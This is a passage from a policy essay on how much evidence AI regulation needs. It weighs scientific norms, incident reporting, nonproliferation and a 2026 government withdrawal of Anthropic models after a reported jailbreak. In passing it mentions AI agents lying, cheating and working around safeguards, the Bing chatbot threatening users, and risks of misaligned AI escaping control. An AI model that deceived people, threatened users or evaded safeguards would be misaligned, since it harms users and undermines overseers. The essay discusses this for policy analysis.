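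Covid doesn't fit the definition, though. By March 2020 there were outbreaks in Italy, Iran and South Korea, and history was full of pandemics, so no informed person could have thought the risk might be zero. The Project anticipates this reply and says that many people at the time dismissed the danger because there was "no evidence" for it. The example therefore counts against that way of thinking more than against the definition. But officials could easily think the same way if they called everything scientists hadn't yet proved "speculative".

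Covid also shows that delay can do harm. If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks for better data will face about 25 times as many. Astronomers had time to wait for better data on YR4 because the possible impact was seven years away.

Research can also turn a speculative risk into an established one. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. The risk was speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because other scientists had serious reasons to think the oceans would absorb the extra gas. Further research removed the doubt, as it did with YR4, but this time it confirmed the danger. Restricting coal in 1896 based on one calculation would have been a mistake. Measuring the carbon dioxide in the air would have been cheap, but nobody began a precise continuous record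 until 1958.

A rough calculation helps to show when it makes sense to wait for research. Say that a disaster would cost 1,000, that preventing it costs 50, and that there is a 10 percent chance the danger is real. Prevention now costs 50. The alternative is to spend 5 on research that will reveal the truth, then pay for prevention only if the danger turns out to be real. If q is the chance that the answer arrives too late, the average cost of waiting is

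5 + 0.1 × [1,000q + 50(1 − q)] = 10 + 95q.

Waiting is better as long as q is below about 42 percent. q was close to zero for YR4, stayed low for decades for the warming Arrhenius predicted, and was high for Covid. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the made-up 10 percent, but a different figure would only move the threshold. If a risk is speculative, research could be valuable, but a government also needs to know how much time it has.

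The AI Futures Project expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. The Project adds that even a crisis 25 or 50 years away can justify some preparation now. Its examples include antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing, which would be easier to deal with if people had started working on them decades ago.

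### Slow science and fast machines

In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, takes a position between the two sides. She is very worried about extinction from AI but sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for scientific evidence.

Cotra compares science to a court. A judge may exclude a rumour about where the defendant was on the night of a crime, even though a perfectly rational observer would give it some weight. Courts have such rules because people are biased, and because looser rules would give the state more freedom to punish people it finds inconvenient. Science has similar norms, including peer review and announcing an experiment's methods in advance. These norms make science slow. Cotra estimates that about eighty years passed between Arrhenius's calculation and anything like a scientific consensus on global warming.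 But the norms also allow people who start with very different beliefs to agree on the results.

Cotra is worried about AI, but thinks that relaxing these norms for it would be much more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI regulation. If officials are allowed to act on a plausible argument about superintelligence, they are also allowed to act on a plausible argument about vaccines, and many more people make bad arguments than good ones.

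But Cotra also thinks the norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. A trial by METR, where Cotra works, illustrates this. In 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks that experienced open-source programmers needed to do anyway. Tasks took about 19 percent longer with AI tools from early 2025, although the programmers believed that AI had made them faster. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants feared having to do their normal tasks without AI, so they dropped out or changed what they worked on.

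This kind of avoidance can hide a large effect. A programmer might have some tasks that take ten hours by hand and two with AI, and others that take two hours either way. If she keeps the ten-hour tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no effect from AI. Her reluctance is evidence that she values the tools, but it can't replace a measurement, because the programmers in the earlier trial valued them too and misjudged how the tools affected their speed.

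Cotra still thinks researchers have "a shot" at a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards before it is too late. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and all three have now happened. Agents have also lied, cheated and worked around safeguards in thousands of public examples. Cotra expects AI's rapid progress to speed up agreement, because each new model gives researchers more to study.

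That seems right for questions about what current models do. It is less convincing on whether people could stop a much more capable system, since the evidence might not exist until the system does. Cotra doesn't say how likely a timely consensus is, or what governments should do without one.

The comparison with courts suggests a partial answer that Cotra doesn't pursue. Courts demand different amounts of evidence for different decisions. Police need less to search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner. Governments could similarly require modest evidence before making an AI developer file a report, and much more before banning its product.

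### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy.

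The report's own estimate has since illustrated the problem it describes. In February 2026, the report estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By December, agents were often finishing jobs that would take a programmer a day or more. "Often" is a weaker standard than "reliably", but a government that had based a rule on the February figure would already need to revise it.

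Bengio and colleagues also describe companies acting without conclusive evidence. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The laboratory trial described above later found no clear benefit to novices from models of that period. The safeguards may therefore have prevented little, but they were far less burdensome than withholding the models, and the companies couldn't have known the trial's result in advance.

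Policymakers can ease the dilemma by choosing policies that produce evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and help generate it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that policymakers set up systems through which leading developers report information that researchers can use.

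Existing sources of evidence are often poor. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it contains the failures that journalists heard about and found interesting. They also say that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. They want governments to consider whether each AI policy will make the risks easier to study. The effect can be mixed. Letting anyone download a model allows researchers to examine it more freely but makes it harder for the company to monitor misuse.

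### When a demand for evidence becomes a delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy needs evidence but warns that too high a standard can prevent people from gathering it. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. After the Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

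A regulator can delay action for years by requiring too much evidence before introducing a reporting rule. If there are 100 serious incidents a year and companies disclose five, a regulator that wants 20 documented cases before acting will wait four years. A reporting rule that captures 60 a year would shorten the wait to four months. But if the regulator also wants 20 cases before introducing that rule, it will still wait four years.

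Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. For instance, researchers can easily catch a language model insulting a group, but subtler prejudice in its associations is harder to detect. A good record can also create false confidence. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and engineers had neglected safety warnings partly because of those successes.

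Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of those who ask for more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The physicist Fred Singer used similar language against climate policy in 1990. In 2024, members of Congress who opposed a California bill on the dangers of advanced AI models complained that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from these models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he said AI rules must rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which called for evidence-based policy, for not disclosing that five of the 17 had ties to companies.

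The conflicts of interest are a good reason to insist on disclosure, but they don't show that the article was wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on strong evidence. The evidence for an AI catastrophe is much thinner, so someone can honestly ask for more. Still, the history shows that governments can't rely on an industry to say when the evidence has become good enough.

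The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani's 2024 article asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies, while Casper and colleagues object mainly to postponing transparency and accountability. A government could satisfy both by requiring developers to document and report risks now, and waiting for stronger evidence before restricting what they build. The decision is harder when that evidence might come too late for a restriction to work.

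### Resilience and nonproliferation

Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences for developers or bans on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience and want governments to reject nonproliferation, because a policy that guards against what one side fears can make what the other side fears more likely.

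If a handful of companies control the best AI, governments have fewer systems to watch, which would help if the main danger were a system that might escape control. But those companies, and any officials who control them, would also gain a great deal of power, which worries people who fear coups and monopolies. Concentration would also create single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a widely used AI model could have similar effects. Only researchers at those companies would have the access needed to study the models closely.

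Narayanan and Kapoor accept that resilience has the opposite weakness. Although open models let hospitals and small firms use AI for defence and make it harder for one company to dominate, nobody could recall a downloadable model that turned out to be dangerous.

| Policy | If people can keep control of AI | If advanced AI is very hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Exposes harms early | Exposes warning signs early |
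| Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids | Limits attacks and accidents | Helps until AI systems far outmatch the defenders |
| Releasing models openly | Spreads defensive tools and limits monopoly | Puts dangerous models beyond recall |
| Licensing a few developers | Concentrates power and weakens competition | Leaves fewer systems to monitor |

The AI Futures Project rejects part of this view. It knows of few if any safety groups that want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and it expects company models to become dangerous well before open ones do. It would rather regulate the companies, or have the United States and China agree to slow down, which it thinks would reduce the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. It also doubts that having more AI developers helps a government respond to a shock. A government that wants to cut off a terrorist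 group's money would find a few large banks easier to deal with than thousands of cryptocurrencies.

The bank example holds for threats that a government can block at a central point, but not for a fault in the banks themselves, which is worse when there are few of them. Rules for large companies can still concentrate power if only the largest can afford to follow them. So an agreement to slow down would reduce both risks only if it bound the leading companies as tightly as their smaller rivals.

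Kapoor and Narayanan make a more practical argument in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had called AI an abnormal technology that needs extraordinary regulation. Nuclear nonproliferation works as well as it does because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck because its main techniques are widely known and downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would therefore have to control more and more of what people can publish. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain.

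If restrictions can delay a threat by only a few months, their value depends on what people do with the time. Suppose hospitals need six months to fix their software, and a hacking model will be public in three. A three-month delay could protect all of them, but it would achieve nothing if they had no money for the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that well-run tests before release could give defenders this kind of head start. They also want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and payments for finding flaws in public systems, neither of which requires restrictions on AI developers.

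Cybersecurity partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than a person can, and defenders have gained a lot from them. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was much less secure, and that teenagers could take down major websites. Resilience is also weakest against misaligned AI, the danger the AI Futures Project fears most, because giving defenders more AI systems doesn't protect them if those systems are themselves misaligned.

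The two sides still agree on many measures, including transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as roughly "75% allies". Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the US government has taken no concrete action on several measures that both sides accept. They blame a political system in which passing laws and coordinating agencies are slow, while a president can restrict a company with one order.

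### The withdrawal of two models

Their essay sets out three marks of an extraordinary government intervention:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that haven't yet happened.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention doesn't need all three to count as extraordinary, but each one raises the standard of justification. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider a restriction more extraordinary if a milder measure could have dealt with the risk. Shortly after they wrote the essay, the US government took a step that closely fits their description.

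On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had to switch the models off for all its customers to be sure of complying.

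Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. By its account, the method consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Tech Policy Press reported that the department eased the order for a list of named organisations about two weeks later. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1.

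The order was precautionary, because nobody has publicly linked the jailbreak to an actual attack. If Anthropic's account is right, the marginal risk was also tiny, since an attacker could have used a different model. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known more than it revealed. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the order. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and argue about the technical details later. The same reasoning would have worked best against Covid. But it is much easier to defend for a short pause than a long one, and the order had no published end date.

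The burden fell mostly on people who had done nothing wrong, including Anthropic's customers. Some were programmers who used the models to repair the kind of flaws that worried the government. Anthropic's own position is less clear, because it hadn't attacked anyone but had built the safeguards and was responsible for how well they worked. If the government had feared that the model itself would break into computers, Anthropic would have been the main party responsible, and this criterion would hardly have applied to it. Kapoor and Narayanan designed the test for misuse, so it suits misalignment less well.

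The government's action matches the third mark most clearly, because it came through a confidential letter, without a hearing or a published standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it didn't follow from formal tests or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. In the government's defence, Congress had given the department power over exports, and letters telling a company that it now needs a licence are an established tool.

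But it is doubtful that this power covers a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, then applied it to nearly all foreigners. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. Yet the same rules don't count giving a foreigner finished software inside the country as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on similar grounds.

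So the withdrawal has all three features, though the first two judgements rely partly on one company's account. Kapoor and Narayanan's test allows such an order if the government has a strong justification, such as evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. The government hasn't published one.

The models came back within weeks, but the order had a longer effect on other companies. Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order on "voluntary" government review of advanced models, which expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order without authority from Congress. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad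 release in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that companies now need the government's approval in practice, because they have seen what can happen to a company without it.

This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that extraordinary powers tend to grow. It also made the evidence harder to examine. The administration reportedly completed its review framework in early August but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still didn't know which models it covered. Outside researchers can't check whether the government's tests measure anything useful, or whether officials treat rival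 companies alike.

Anthropic and Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, both think the government should have some power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. An order under such a law could still be precautionary and burden a company for what its customers might do, but the government would have to disclose the order and defend it before a judge.
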